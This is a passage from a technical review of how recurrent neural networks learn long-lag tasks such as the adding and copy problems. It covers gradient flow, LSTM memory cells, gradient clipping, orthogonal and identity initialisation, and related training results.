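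*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) examines recurrent networks trained on a more natural task than the adding problem, judging whether a text is positive or negative. Across 1,000 test texts, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along a line, words such as "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The networks were adding up evidence and ignoring distractors, much as the adding problem requires.

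Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how gradient descent can build such a store. Their networks have no nonlinearity and learn to output a slowly fading running total of random noise. When the starting weights are small, the input and readout weights first line up with each other. Then one eigenvalue of the recurrent weights breaks away from the rest and grows until it gives the required memory. In a simplified version with fixed input and readout weights, where the target total does not fade at all, the remaining leak $c$ follows

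$$c(s)^3 = c(0)^3 - \tfrac{9}{2}\,s$$

where $s$ is training time. Halving the leak takes seven eighths of the total time, and the other half disappears in the last eighth. That matches the long plateau and sudden drop in error that networks often show on the adding problem, although the match is only suggestive, because this network gets a correction at every moment and has no distractors to exclude.

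Networks with nonlinearities usually end up with an approximation. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) studies networks that learned to track an angle by adding up its changes. These networks had a limited number of separate resting states instead of a continuous set, and over long times their average error was roughly inversely proportional to that number. Two networks could perform equally well at their training duration but differ greatly at longer ones. A low error on the adding problem at T = 200 is therefore weak evidence that the same network would hold its total for 2,000 steps.

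### A state that rotates: the copy task

The copy task usually accompanies the adding problem. The network reads a short list of S symbols, then a run of blanks ending with a recall signal, and must then output the list in order. It is trained on its output at every step, but until the recall signal the correct output is always "blank".

A state that stands still cannot solve this task. If each symbol simply added its code to the total, the list "a, b" would leave the same state as "b, a". Henaff and colleagues solve it with a state that rotates. A minimal example needs two hidden units, which hold the coordinates of a point, and a quarter turn at every step. The symbol "a" adds 1 to the first coordinate and "b" subtracts 1 from it:

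| Step | Input | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 | blank |
| 2 | b | −1 | 1 | blank |
| 3 | blank | −1 | −1 | blank |
| 4 | recall signal | 1 | −1 | blank |
| 5 | blank | 1 | 1 | a |
| 6 | blank | −1 | 1 | b |

At step 5, the "a" has made a full turn and is back in the first coordinate, while the "b" has made three quarters of a turn and is in the second. The "b" returns to the first coordinate at step 6. The readout needs only the first coordinate and another unit that keeps the output blank until the recall signal.

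Longer lists and larger alphabets need more pairs of units. In the general construction, each pair turns at its own randomly chosen speed, and all return to their starting positions together after T + S steps, where T is the delay and S is the number of symbols. Between those moments the pairs point in unrelated directions, so the symbols that are not due largely cancel out. The remaining interference has a variance of about (S − 1)/d for d pairs, while the signal has size 1. For ten symbols and 128 pairs, the variance is about 0.07.

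Rotating the hidden state at each step would give wrong sums in the adding problem. With a quarter turn per step, the readout would add a marked number from 4 steps earlier, omit one from 1 step earlier and subtract one from 2 steps earlier.

### Starting from the identity or from random rotations

These constructions suggest that the best starting weights depend on the task. The identity matrix makes each hidden unit keep its own value, which is close to the adding solution. A random orthogonal matrix rotates the state in many planes at different speeds, which is close to the copying solution. Both matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the state's length. The identity's eigenvalues are all 1, while those of a random orthogonal matrix are spread around the unit circle.

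Henaff and colleagues tested this with networks whose state update is linear, as in their hand-built solutions. They trained eight networks of each kind for each task and length, along with LSTMs. The adding sequences had 200, 400 and 750 steps, but at 750 they ran only one network from each initialization.

| Network | Adding problem, 128 units | Copy task, 80 units |
|---|---|---|
| Identity start | Learned it efficiently | Never learned it |
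| Random orthogonal start | Learned it after a very long time or not at all | Learned it almost immediately |
| LSTM | Learned it easily | Struggled to beat the baseline, then learned it |

Training rarely turned one kind of matrix into the other, although this was possible in principle and both kinds of network had the same number of adjustable weights.

A change to the readout lets the same initialization work for both the copy task and the adding problem. The modified readout groups the hidden units in pairs and gives the output layer the length of each pair, $\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$, as well as the raw values. Rotation changes a pair's direction but not its length, so a number stored as a length is preserved as the state rotates. With this pooling and a mild penalty that kept the recurrent matrix close to orthogonal, networks with a random orthogonal initialization learned the copy task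 easily and approximately solved the adding problem, though more slowly than networks with an identity initialization. The solution may have stayed approximate because the lengths of two vectors add exactly only when the vectors point in the same direction.

Pooling did not help when Henaff and colleagues put the recall signal at a random position. The rotating solution has a fixed period, so it fails if the recall can come at any time. At T = 100, none of the networks with linear updates beat chance, while an LSTM learned the task slowly. The earlier results also depended on the linear update. Henaff and colleagues report in their reply to reviewers, which ICML has put online, that networks with orthogonal initialization and a nonlinear update did not solve the tasks at long lags.

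### Does the adding problem favour the LSTM?

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the multiplication problem to answer the objection that adding suits the LSTM's design. At T = 100 the LSTM needed 482,000 sequences to reach the looser of their two stopping rules, and it then got 139 of 2,560 test sequences wrong. It needed 1,273,000 to reach the stricter one, with 14 wrong. Adding had taken 74,000. They took the looser rule as the point where the network had learned to store both numbers, and the remaining 791,000 sequences as fine-tuning of the output. (Their table also lists mean squared errors of 0.0223 and 0.0139. These are probably average absolute errors, because with only 14 sequences outside the tolerance the mean squared error could not exceed about 0.007.)

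The comparison with adding is loose because the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.5 and the numbers had a different range. Results were also reported only for T = 100. The objection still partly applies to multiplication, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a network that learned to store logarithms could solve the task by adding them.

Another of their experiments is a better answer to the objection. The network reads 100 to 110 symbols. Two of them, placed far apart, are each either X or Y, and the network must report which of the four ordered pairs it saw. A plain sum would be the same for "X, Y" and "Y, X". The LSTM learned this task after about 31,000 sequences, and a version of the task with three such symbols after about 571,000.

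Multiplication is also harder, or at least different, for other networks. Talathi and Vartak (2015), in *Improving Performance of Recurrent Neural Network with ReLU Nonlinearity*, trained networks of 100 rectified units on products at T = 50, 100 and 200. When the networks started from an identity matrix, fewer than half of the test answers fell within 0.04 of the target. When they started from a matrix that holds the state along one direction and lets it fade along all others, more than 90% did. An LSTM's built-in adder does not guarantee the best result on sums either. Schmidt and colleagues compared networks with 40 hidden units each, and an LSTM did worse on both adding and multiplication than a network started from the identity, even though the LSTM had about four times as many weights and twice as many passes through the training data. Henaff and colleagues, whose LSTM solved the adding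 problem easily, suspect that such disagreements come from differences between LSTM variants.

### Duration and precision, not capacity

The answer to the adding problem lies between 0 and 2, and the original tolerance allows an error of 0.08 in either direction, so a network has to distinguish only about 12 values, which is less than 4 bits of information. A copy task with ten symbols from an alphabet of eight needs 30 bits. Henaff and colleagues told the reviewers that the number of hidden units needed for copying grows with the length of the list and the logarithm of the alphabet size, but not with the delay. In both tasks, a longer delay requires more accurate weights. The adding problem also requires an accurate real number at the end, unlike the recall task of Kholodniak and Prokhorov, in which the network has to remember one of eight symbols with only zeros in between.

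Dobson and Ragni, in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, put more weight on capacity. They argue that recurrent networks fail at long lags partly because the effects of different inputs on the state come to point in the same few directions, so the state no longer keeps the inputs distinct. They compared three networks with eight hidden units per time step (2,000 units at T = 250). The ordinary network diverged. The orthogonal network did no better than predicting the mean on the adding problem at T = 100 and T = 250. The third network, which shifts its contents down one slot at each step to keep every input in a separate place, solved both lengths. It also solved the copy task with delays of 100 and 250, where the orthogonal network eventually failed. These results show that a large state can make learning easier, not that the adding problem requires one, since one unit suffices.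 A state that grows with the sequence also avoids the compression that a recurrent network normally has to perform.

A reviewer whose comments ICML published objected that the copy task and the adding problem only require a network to keep information for a certain time, whereas real applications also require it to delete what has become irrelevant and to cope with noise. The objection fits the copy task better, because the adding problem at least requires the network to ignore hundreds of irrelevant numbers. But neither task requires it to erase stored information, so the 1997 LSTM could manage without a forget gate.

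## Sending the error signal back to the marked steps

A network with the right weights can hold two numbers for hundreds of steps, but training can find those weights only if the error signal from the end of the sequence reaches the steps where the marked numbers arrived.

### One factor for every step

The Jacobian of a step is the table of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the old one. It gives the change in each entry of $h_i$ that follows from a small change in each entry of $h_{i-1}$. Write $J_i$ for this table and $E$ for the loss, which depends only on the output after the last step $T$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for a weight $\theta$ as

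$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{k+1}\; \frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

In the term for step $k$, the first factor is the error signal at the last state, and the Jacobians carry it back to step $k$. The last factor is the direct effect of the weight on $h_k$, ignoring its effect through earlier states. If a marked number arrives at step 2, only the term for $k = 2$ includes the weight's direct effect on how that number enters the state. For the simple tanh network, $J_i = D_i U$, where $U$ is the recurrent weight matrix and $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of the tanh slopes at step $i$.

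With one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, every Jacobian equals the recurrent weight $u$, and the signal at a lag of $k$ steps is $u^k$ times the final error. At a lag of 500, a weight of 0.99 multiplies the error by 0.0066, and a weight of 1.01 multiplies it by 145. A 2% difference in one weight therefore changes the signal by a factor of about 22,000.

A squashing function such as tanh makes the error signal more likely to shrink. A tanh unit with a state of 0.5 has a slope of 0.75, so even with a recurrent weight of 1, the signal would shrink to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of its original size over 100 steps at that state.

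The gradient terms from distant steps are small, but the main problem is that they are much smaller than the terms from recent steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber point out that a higher learning rate does not help, because it scales all terms equally. With $u = 0.99$, a number at a lag of 500 enters the gradient of the input weight with a factor of 0.0066, while the factors of the last 100 steps add up to 63. In the adding problem, nearly all of those recent inputs are distractors. Adding hidden units does not reliably help either. It gives the error more paths to travel back along, but their contributions can have opposite signs and cancel.

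### Conditions for vanishing and exploding

In a linear network the product of Jacobians is a power of $U$, so its size at long lags depends on the eigenvalues of $U$. Pascanu and colleagues show that the signal vanishes if the largest absolute value of these eigenvalues is below 1, and can explode only if it is above 1.

For a network with a curve, let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope the curve can have, and let $\lVert U \rVert$ be the largest singular value of $U$, which is the most that $U$ can stretch any vector. Then

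$$\lVert J_i \rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert U \rVert$$

If $\lVert U \rVert$ is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, every step shrinks the signal by at least a fixed factor, so the signal vanishes exponentially. The threshold is 1 for tanh, whose steepest slope is 1, and 4 for the logistic function, whose steepest slope is 1/4. The signal can explode only if $\lVert U \rVert$ exceeds the threshold.

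Pascanu and colleagues state this condition for the largest eigenvalue, although their proof needs the largest singular value. The difference matters. Take

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad DU = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of $U$ are 0, but the signal can still grow. If the network rests at a point where the two units have slopes of 1 and 0.25, the Jacobian $DU$ has an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the signal grows by half at every step. The largest singular value of $U$ is 4, so the correct condition does not guarantee that the signal vanishes.

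Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain that the error signal can fade even when the weights are large, because larger weights push logistic units towards the flat ends of their curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. They saw the effect at very short lags in a test where the network had to predict the last symbol of a sequence, which was the same as the first. They trained a simple recurrent network with real-time recurrent learning, which computes the same gradient as backpropagation through time but works forward in time. The network learned the task in seven ninths of the trials at a delay of 4 steps and in none at a delay of 10. The LSTM learned it in every trial at a delay of 100.

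### Reliable storage against a usable gradient

In 1994 Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved that badly chosen weights are not the only cause of this problem. Bengio and Frasconi's *Credit Assignment through Time* summarises the result for a network that has to store a bit despite noise in its state. Where the derivative of the state update is greater than 1 in size, small disturbances grow and the network can lose the bit. Where it is less than 1, the network can hold the bit reliably, but the gradient vanishes exponentially.

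One tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 shows both cases. Without input, its update is $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, which has resting states at 0 and about ±0.958. At 0.958 the derivative is 0.17, so each step removes five sixths of any disturbance, and the unit can store "yes" as 0.958 and "no" as −0.958 for as long as necessary. But the same factor reduces the error signal to less than two parts in a hundred million after ten steps. At 0 the derivative is 2, so the error signal does not shrink, but every disturbance doubles at each step and soon pushes the unit to one of the other two resting states.

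The adding problem falls between these cases. To store an arbitrary real number, a network needs a derivative of exactly 1, so that disturbances neither shrink nor grow. The 1994 result does not rule this out, because it applies to resting states that attract nearby states exponentially fast.

Bengio and Frasconi looked for training methods that did not rely on gradients. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights, was robust but very slow. Their most promising method replaced the continuous hidden state with a small set of discrete states and passed back targets instead of gradients. It did much better than backpropagation on their two test problems, one of which was to classify a noisy sequence by its first three elements. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that the method would need an unacceptable number of discrete states to solve the adding problem.

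### Constant error flow in the memory cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that the error signal in a unit connected only to itself stays constant if the slope of the unit's activation function times its recurrent weight equals 1 at every step. This holds for every state only if the activation function is linear, and the simplest choice is the identity function with a recurrent weight of 1. They called this the constant error carrousel, and it is the core of the LSTM's memory cell.

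Gates control what enters and leaves the cell, and they also scale the error. Suppose an error arrives at the cell's output at step $t$ and leaves the cell $q$ steps earlier to adjust the input weights. The cell multiplies it by

$$o_t \; s_t \; i_{t-q} \; r_{t-q}$$

where $o$ and $i$ are the output and input gates, $s_t$ is the slope of the curve through which the network reads the cell, and $r_{t-q}$ is the slope of the curve through which new content enters. The factor depends on the gates at the two ends and contains nothing that compounds with $q$. With the output gate half open, both curves at their steepest (0.5 and 1) and the input gate at 0.047, the value that a starting bias of −3 gives, the factor is about 0.012 at a lag of 50 and also at a lag of 500.

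This constancy depends on an approximation. The cell's output feeds back into the gates and into the candidate $g$ for new content, so the full derivative of the cell from one step to the next is

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = 1 + \frac{\partial i_t}{\partial c_{t-1}}\, g_t + i_t\, \frac{\partial g_t}{\partial c_{t-1}}$$

If the two extra terms added 0.01 at every step, the signal would grow 145-fold over 500 steps, as it does with a recurrent weight of 1.01. An error could also leave a cell through its input gate, re-enter through its output gate and circulate. The 1997 algorithm sets the extra terms to zero. Errors that reach a gate or the cell's input still adjust the weights there but go no further back in time, so only errors that stay inside the cell travel back many steps.

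The cut also lets the program carry a few derivatives forward with the cell instead of storing every past state, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the sequence. However, because of the cut, the algorithm no longer follows the exact gradient and has trouble with tasks such as delayed XOR.

Full backpropagation through time keeps the extra terms. Pascanu and colleagues note that the LSTM does not explicitly address exploding gradients. A forget gate can also make gradients vanish, because it replaces the 1 in the derivative with its own value.

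### The long stay at the baseline

On the adding problem, the error often stays near the baseline for a long time and then falls quickly, partly because the network must first learn to use the marker. The error signal also shrinks on its way back to the marked steps, which lengthens the delay. With one linear unit and a lag of 100 steps, 0.6% of the signal gets back when the recurrent weight is 0.95, 4.8% when it is 0.97 and 37% when it is 0.99. As the network gets better at storing the marked values, more of the signal reaches those steps, so learning starts slowly and accelerates.

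Small starting weights add another delay. Williams, Payeur and Lajoie (2026), in *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning*, studied linear recurrent networks that learn to reproduce the output of another linear network from random input, with a loss only at the last step. In the simplest case the learner has an input weight $w$, a recurrent weight $u$ and a readout weight $v$. The gradient for $v$ has $w$ as a factor, the gradient for $w$ has $v$, and the gradient for $u$ has both. If $v$ and $w$ are 0, all three gradients are 0, whatever the value of $u$. The network then outputs 0, which is the average target, so the loss equals the baseline.

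This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if $v$ and $w$ move away from 0 together. For small values of both, the equations of Williams and colleagues reduce to

$$\frac{dv}{ds} = c\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{ds} = c\,v, \qquad c = \frac{v_* w_*}{1 - u\,u_*}$$

where $s$ is training time and the starred weights belong to the network that supplies the targets. Both weights grow exponentially at the rate $c$, so the escape takes a time of about $\ln(1/\sigma)/c$ from starting weights of size $\sigma$. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.1 makes it three times as long. The recurrent weight has a larger effect. If the target network has $u_* = 0.99$ and $v_* w_* = 1$, then $c$ is 1 for a learner that starts with $u = 0$ and about 50 for one that starts with $u = 0.99$. At the same learning rate, the second learner leaves the baseline about fifty times sooner.

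Williams and colleagues found the same saddle when training truncates the backward pass after one step. Their networks have no marker to discover or distractors to exclude, so the saddle can explain only part of the plateau on the adding problem.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that early in training an LSTM can often reduce its error without storing anything over time, for example by using a memory cell as a constant offset for other units. Freeing such a cell for storage can take a long time. They suggested adding a cell each time the error stops falling, or starting the output gates nearly closed, at different levels, so that the network starts using the cells one after another.

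### Early repairs for simple networks

Other researchers kept the simple recurrent network and changed how training used its gradient. Martens and Sutskever (2011), in *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, used the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. If the slope and curvature in some direction have both shrunk to one millionth, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by 10⁻⁸ in that direction, while a method that divides the slope by the curvature moves them by 1. Hessian-free optimisation approximates this division without writing out the full table of curvatures, which would be far too large. It needs only products of that table with a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as one forward and backward pass.

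Large steps are safe only where the curvature describes the loss well. The usual safeguard, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. A constant of 0.1 would cut the step in the example from 1 to 0.00001, losing the advantage of using curvature. Martens and Sutskever therefore added a penalty on changes to the hidden states, because a small change in the recurrent weights can alter the states greatly after hundreds of time steps. This structural damping limits updates that would change the states too much, so the constant can stay small.

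Martens and Sutskever trained networks with 100 hidden units on the adding problem, with T at 30, 50, 100 and 200, and on six other tasks with long lags. Their method could solve problems that gradient descent had failed to solve, though with some random starting weights it ended in a poor solution. It also needed considerably more computation than an LSTM. They counted a run as failed only after 50,000 batches of 1,000 sequences, or 50 million sequences, whereas the 1997 LSTM had needed 74,000 sequences on average at T = 100. According to Pascanu and colleagues, the method's success rate on the adding problem declined as the length approached 200. The method also had difficulty with XOR, which Martens and Sutskever attributed to the fact that using only one marked input gives no partial solution.

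Pascanu and colleagues distinguished exploding gradients from vanishing ones and attributed exploding gradients to steep walls in the loss surface. Suppose a linear unit with recurrent weight $u$ and no input starts at 1 and should still be at 1 after 100 steps, so the correct weight is $u = 1$. At $u = 0.95$ the unit ends at 0.006, and the gradient of half the squared error is −0.6. At $u = 1.05$ it ends at 131, and the gradient is about 1.6 million. With a learning rate of 0.001, the next update would move the weight by about 1,600 and wipe out everything learned so far.

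Their remedy, gradient clipping, sets a maximum for the length of the gradient vector:

$$\text{if } \lVert g \rVert \ge c, \quad \text{replace } g \text{ with } \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g$$

The gradient keeps its direction. With a maximum norm of 6, the update in the example lowers the weight by 0.006, from 1.05 to 1.044. Mikolov had earlier clipped each entry of the gradient separately, and Pascanu and colleagues found that the two versions behave similarly in practice.

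Clipping cannot restore a signal that has vanished. On the task of reporting the order of two symbols, gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps with or without clipping. Pascanu and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

$$\Omega = \sum_k \left( \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\partial E}{\partial h_{k+1}}\, J_{k+1} \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \dfrac{\partial E}{\partial h_{k+1}} \right\rVert} - 1 \right)^2$$

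The fraction is the length of the error signal after one step back divided by its length before, and the penalty is zero when every step preserves the length. The penalty applies only to the direction in which the error travels, so the network can still forget in other directions.

The argument for a separate penalty fits the adding problem well. Stronger links to the distant past make the output more sensitive to the marked numbers, but also to all the distractors in between. The error may therefore rise at first, and the network can learn to ignore the distractors only once an error signal reaches them. A method that always reduces the loss would never take a first step that raises the error. The penalty also pushes the network closer to the region where gradients explode, so the method also clips gradients.

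The adding-problem experiment used 50 tanh units, a clipping maximum of 6 and a weight of 0.5 on the penalty. A single network trained on lengths from 50 to 200 met the success criterion every time, and its error rate stayed below 1% on sequences of up to 400 steps. This shows that a simple network can learn the task without gates, but it is weaker evidence about long lags than the 1997 LSTM results. Both marks fall in the first half of the sequence, so the lag at length 200 is at least about 100, compared with 500 in the longest LSTM experiment. Training also included lags of about 25, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had deliberately excluded.

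### Sensitivity when the recurrent weight is close to 1

Learning can still be difficult when the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) describe one reason, which they call the curse of memory, in *Recurrent neural networks: vanishing and exploding gradients are not the end of the story*. The network uses the same recurrent weight at every step, and when its memory is long, the effects of changing that weight accumulate over many steps. A small change in the weight therefore has a large effect on the state, even when the weight stays below 1 and the network is stable.

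For one linear unit, $h_t = u\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, with independent random inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, their formulas reduce to

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t^2] = \frac{1}{1-u^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{du}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+u^2}{(1-u^2)^3}$$

The square roots of these quantities give typical sizes:

| Recurrent weight | Typical size of the state | Typical change in the state per unit change in the weight | That change relative to the size of the state |
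|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 501 | 71 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 15,800 | 707 |

Each time the weight gets ten times closer to 1, the relative sensitivity rises tenfold. Correlated inputs and inputs with a non-zero average raise it further. When the adding problem uses numbers from 0 to 1, their average is 1/2. For a unit that does not yet filter out the distractors, at a weight of 0.99, this average contributes about 5,000 to the sensitivity, while the random variation of the numbers contributes about 145. The original range from −1 to 1 avoids this because its average is zero.

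If a unit with recurrent weight $u = 1$ holds a marked number for 500 steps, every Jacobian is 1 and the error signal arrives intact. Yet the output changes 500 times as fast with the recurrent weight as with the input weight. The curvature of the squared error, which limits the size of a safe update, is 250,000 times as large for the recurrent weight. Gradient descent with one learning rate for all weights must therefore either take tiny steps in the input weight or risk overshooting in the recurrent one.

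Optimisers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size, can compensate if the sensitive directions line up with individual weights. In a fully connected recurrent network these directions usually don't line up, because each entry of $U$ affects nearly all the eigenvalues. Zucchet and Orvieto tested this by training networks of 64 units to imitate a random linear network of 10 units on sequences of 300 steps. When the target network had a long memory, a fully connected linear recurrent network did much worse than a linear recurrent unit, a design in which each unit feeds only itself, even though the fully connected network had about ten times as many weights. Letting its units interact only in small groups closed most of the gap.

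Gates offer a similar advantage. An LSTM's forget gate plays the role of $u$, but training adjusts the input to the gate's logistic curve, whose slope at a value $f$ is $f(1-f)$. This slope shrinks as $f$ approaches 1, which almost exactly cancels the growth in the table's last column. Per unit change in the gate's input, the state changes by about 0.7 of its typical size, whether $f$ is 0.99 or 0.999. This calculation treats the gate as constant, whereas a real gate changes with the input. Zucchet and Orvieto found that this approximation caused only small errors in GRUs at the start of training. They also note that orthogonal recurrent matrices, which prevent vanishing and exploding gradients, may remain just as sensitive. Their imitation tasks had a loss at every step, so those tasks do not measure how much the effect slows learning from a single loss at the end.

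### How much data a lag requires

A weak error signal could still teach the network something if training averaged over enough sequences. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, works out how many sequences are enough. The central quantity is $f(\ell)$, the total strength with which inputs at lag $\ell$ influence the weight updates, including the effects of both the gates and the optimiser. Averaging over $N$ sequences reduces the noise in the gradient in proportion to $N^{-1/\kappa}$, and training can detect a dependence only if $f(\ell)$ is above that noise. The number of sequences needed therefore grows as

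$$N(\ell) \propto f(\ell)^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how often extreme values occur in the noise. For Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ is 2, which gives $\kappa = 2$ and the square-root law. Noise with more frequent extremes has a lower $\alpha$ and a higher $\kappa$.

The way $f$ fades matters more than the amount of data. Moving from a lag of 50 to a lag of 500 multiplies the data needed as follows:

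| How the influence fades | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as $0.99^{\ell}$ | 8,500 times | 780,000 times |
| As a power law, $1/\ell$ | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With the exponential fade and bell-shaped noise, doubling the data extends the reachable lag by only about 34 steps, regardless of its current length. With the power law, doubling the data extends the lag by 41%.

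The 1997 LSTM needed 11.5 times as many sequences when the shortest lag rose from 50 to 500, a much smaller increase than would be required if the error faded by a factor of 0.99 per step. The error inside its cells does not fade, so the increase probably comes from the larger number of distractors and the greater precision needed for long storage. The comparison is loose because Livi's formula gives the amount of data needed to detect a dependence, not to learn the whole task.

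Livi's analysis keeps only the leading part of the Jacobian product, which follows each unit's own gates and omits most of the interaction between units. This approximation ranked the lags by strength in almost exactly the same order as the full product. Livi also warns that gate values below 1 eventually make the error signal fade exponentially in any real network, so a power law can hold only over a limited range of lags.

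A network can approximate a power law by combining units that forget at different speeds. Three units with forget gates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have a combined influence of 2.24 at a lag of 10, 1.27 at 100 and 0.37 at 1,000. Over the same lags, the influence of a single unit at 0.99 falls from 0.90 to 0.37 to 0.00004.

Livi (2026) argues in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning* that whether a trained network has such a spread depends on its training as well as its design. In this model, the systematic part of the weight updates pulls all units towards similar forgetting speeds, while rare, very large random updates push a few units towards much longer memories. If the large updates are strong enough, the spread survives and the influence fades as a power law; otherwise it fades exponentially. Extreme noise raises the amount of data needed for a given fade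 in the other paper, but it can also slow the fade in this one.

The network must also be able to use the noise. When Livi injected large random updates into a network with frozen gates, its influence still faded exponentially. A network with one trainable gate per unit developed a wide range of forgetting speeds and a slow fade, and its slowest units showed the large random changes that the model predicts. This agrees with the model but does not prove that the noise caused the slow fade, and Livi leaves open that other mechanisms could have caused it.

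## Gates, starting weights and recurrent matrices

Most designs that learn the adding problem at long lengths either start the network close to perfect storage or keep it close throughout training.

### Rectified units that start from the identity

Le and colleagues replaced tanh with a rectifier and initialized the recurrent matrix to the identity, so at the start of training the error signal passes back unchanged through every active unit. They drew the other weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the inputs initially barely change the state.

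The identity-started network was compared with an LSTM and a tanh network, each with 100 units, at T = 150, 200, 300 and 400. The results for each length are the best from nine learning rates and four clipping thresholds. The tanh network gave a good result only at T = 150. The identity-started network converged as well as the LSTM, which had about four times as many weights. Both had some difficulty at T = 400.

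Le and colleagues also tried four starting biases for the LSTM's forget gate. The best was 1 at T = 150, 4 at T = 200 and T = 300, and 10 at T = 400. With a bias of 1 the gate keeps about 73% of the cell's content at each step, with 4 it keeps 98.2%, and with 10 it keeps 99.995%, which is almost the same as the 1997 design, which had no forget gate. At T = 400, then, the LSTM also did best when it started with almost perfect storage.

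### Matrices that preserve length

Even if the recurrent matrix starts as the identity, training can move it to values at which gradients explode. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore kept the matrix unitary (the complex-number counterpart of orthogonal) throughout training. They built it as a product of rotations of single entries, reflections, a fixed shuffle and Fourier transforms, each of which is a simple unitary matrix. For 512 hidden units, this takes 3,584 adjustable numbers, whereas a full complex matrix has more than 260,000 entries.

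A unitary matrix limits how much the error signal can grow, but the signal can still shrink through the nonlinearity. On the adding problem, Arjovsky and colleagues found that before training, the signal did not shrink as it passed back through their unitary network, while it vanished exponentially in the other networks. After 100 updates it shrank in all of them, though least in the unitary one.

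The unitary network and the LSTM both clearly beat the mean predictor up to T = 400. At T = 750 neither reached zero error, but the unitary network did better, with about 9,000 weights to the LSTM's 60,000.

The identity-started network did not beat the mean predictor at any length in these experiments, including T = 100. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to their learning rate of 0.001, compared with the 10⁻⁸ they say Le and colleagues used. But Le and colleagues list 10⁻⁸ for classifying images pixel by pixel, and 0.01 for the adding problem. The optimiser may matter more. Arjovsky and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a rate of 0.001 can still produce large steps when gradients are small.

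Preserving everything is also a disadvantage in a task full of distractors. *Kronecker Recurrent Units* (2017) attributes the weaker results of strictly unitary networks to their retaining noise, and replaces the strict rule with a penalty that lets the matrix depart from unitarity. Its network has 512 units but only about 3,000 weights, because it builds the recurrent matrix from 2 × 2 blocks. It outperformed the other networks at T = 100, 200, 400 and 750.

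### Rescaled updates and shortcuts through time

Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, kept the network whose recurrent matrix starts as the identity but changed the training method. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes, but ordinary gradient descent updates the two versions differently. Their method, path-SGD, removes this difference by dividing each weight's update by a factor $\kappa$ that depends on all the paths from input to output that use the weight.

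For one unit with input weight $w$, recurrent weight $u$ and readout weight $v$, the version that they used in their experiments gives

$$\kappa_w = v^2 \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} u^{2k}, \qquad \kappa_u = v^2 w^2 \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} k\,u^{2(k-1)}$$

At T = 750 with all three weights equal to 1, $\kappa_w$ is 750 and $\kappa_u$ is 280,875. The same gradient therefore changes the recurrent weight about 375 times less than the input weight. This helps because a long memory makes the output far more sensitive to the recurrent weight. The complete formula has another term, which would raise the ratio to more than 180,000 in this example. Neyshabur and colleagues dropped it because it takes a lot of computation and made almost no difference in a test on text with a 200-unit network. They note that it matters more for small networks and long sequences.

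With 100 hidden units and ordinary gradient descent, the network whose recurrent matrix started as the identity learned the task at T = 100 and T = 400 but stayed at the baseline at T = 750. With path-SGD, its error at T = 750 rounded to zero, but it failed at T = 1,000.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks*, shortened the error's path through an LSTM by adding connections from each step to the step 30 later. A signal can then cross 750 steps in 25 jumps. If each jump or single step kept 90% of the signal, 7% would remain after 25 jumps and practically nothing after 750 single steps. Their ordinary LSTM learned up to T = 400 and failed at T = 750. The LSTM with the added connections learned both T = 750 and T = 1,000, with 90 units instead of 128 to keep the number of weights about equal.

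### Chrono initialisation

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived a rule for the starting biases of gates. They asked what a network needs in order to handle the same data at a different speed, for example with each symbol repeated ten times. A simple network generally cannot do this with the same number of units. A network can if each unit replaces only a share $g$ of its state at every step:

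$$h_t = (1-g)\,h_{t-1} + g\,n_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the new content. If the speed varies within the sequence, $g$ has to vary too, and the network must compute it from the input, which makes $g$ a gate.

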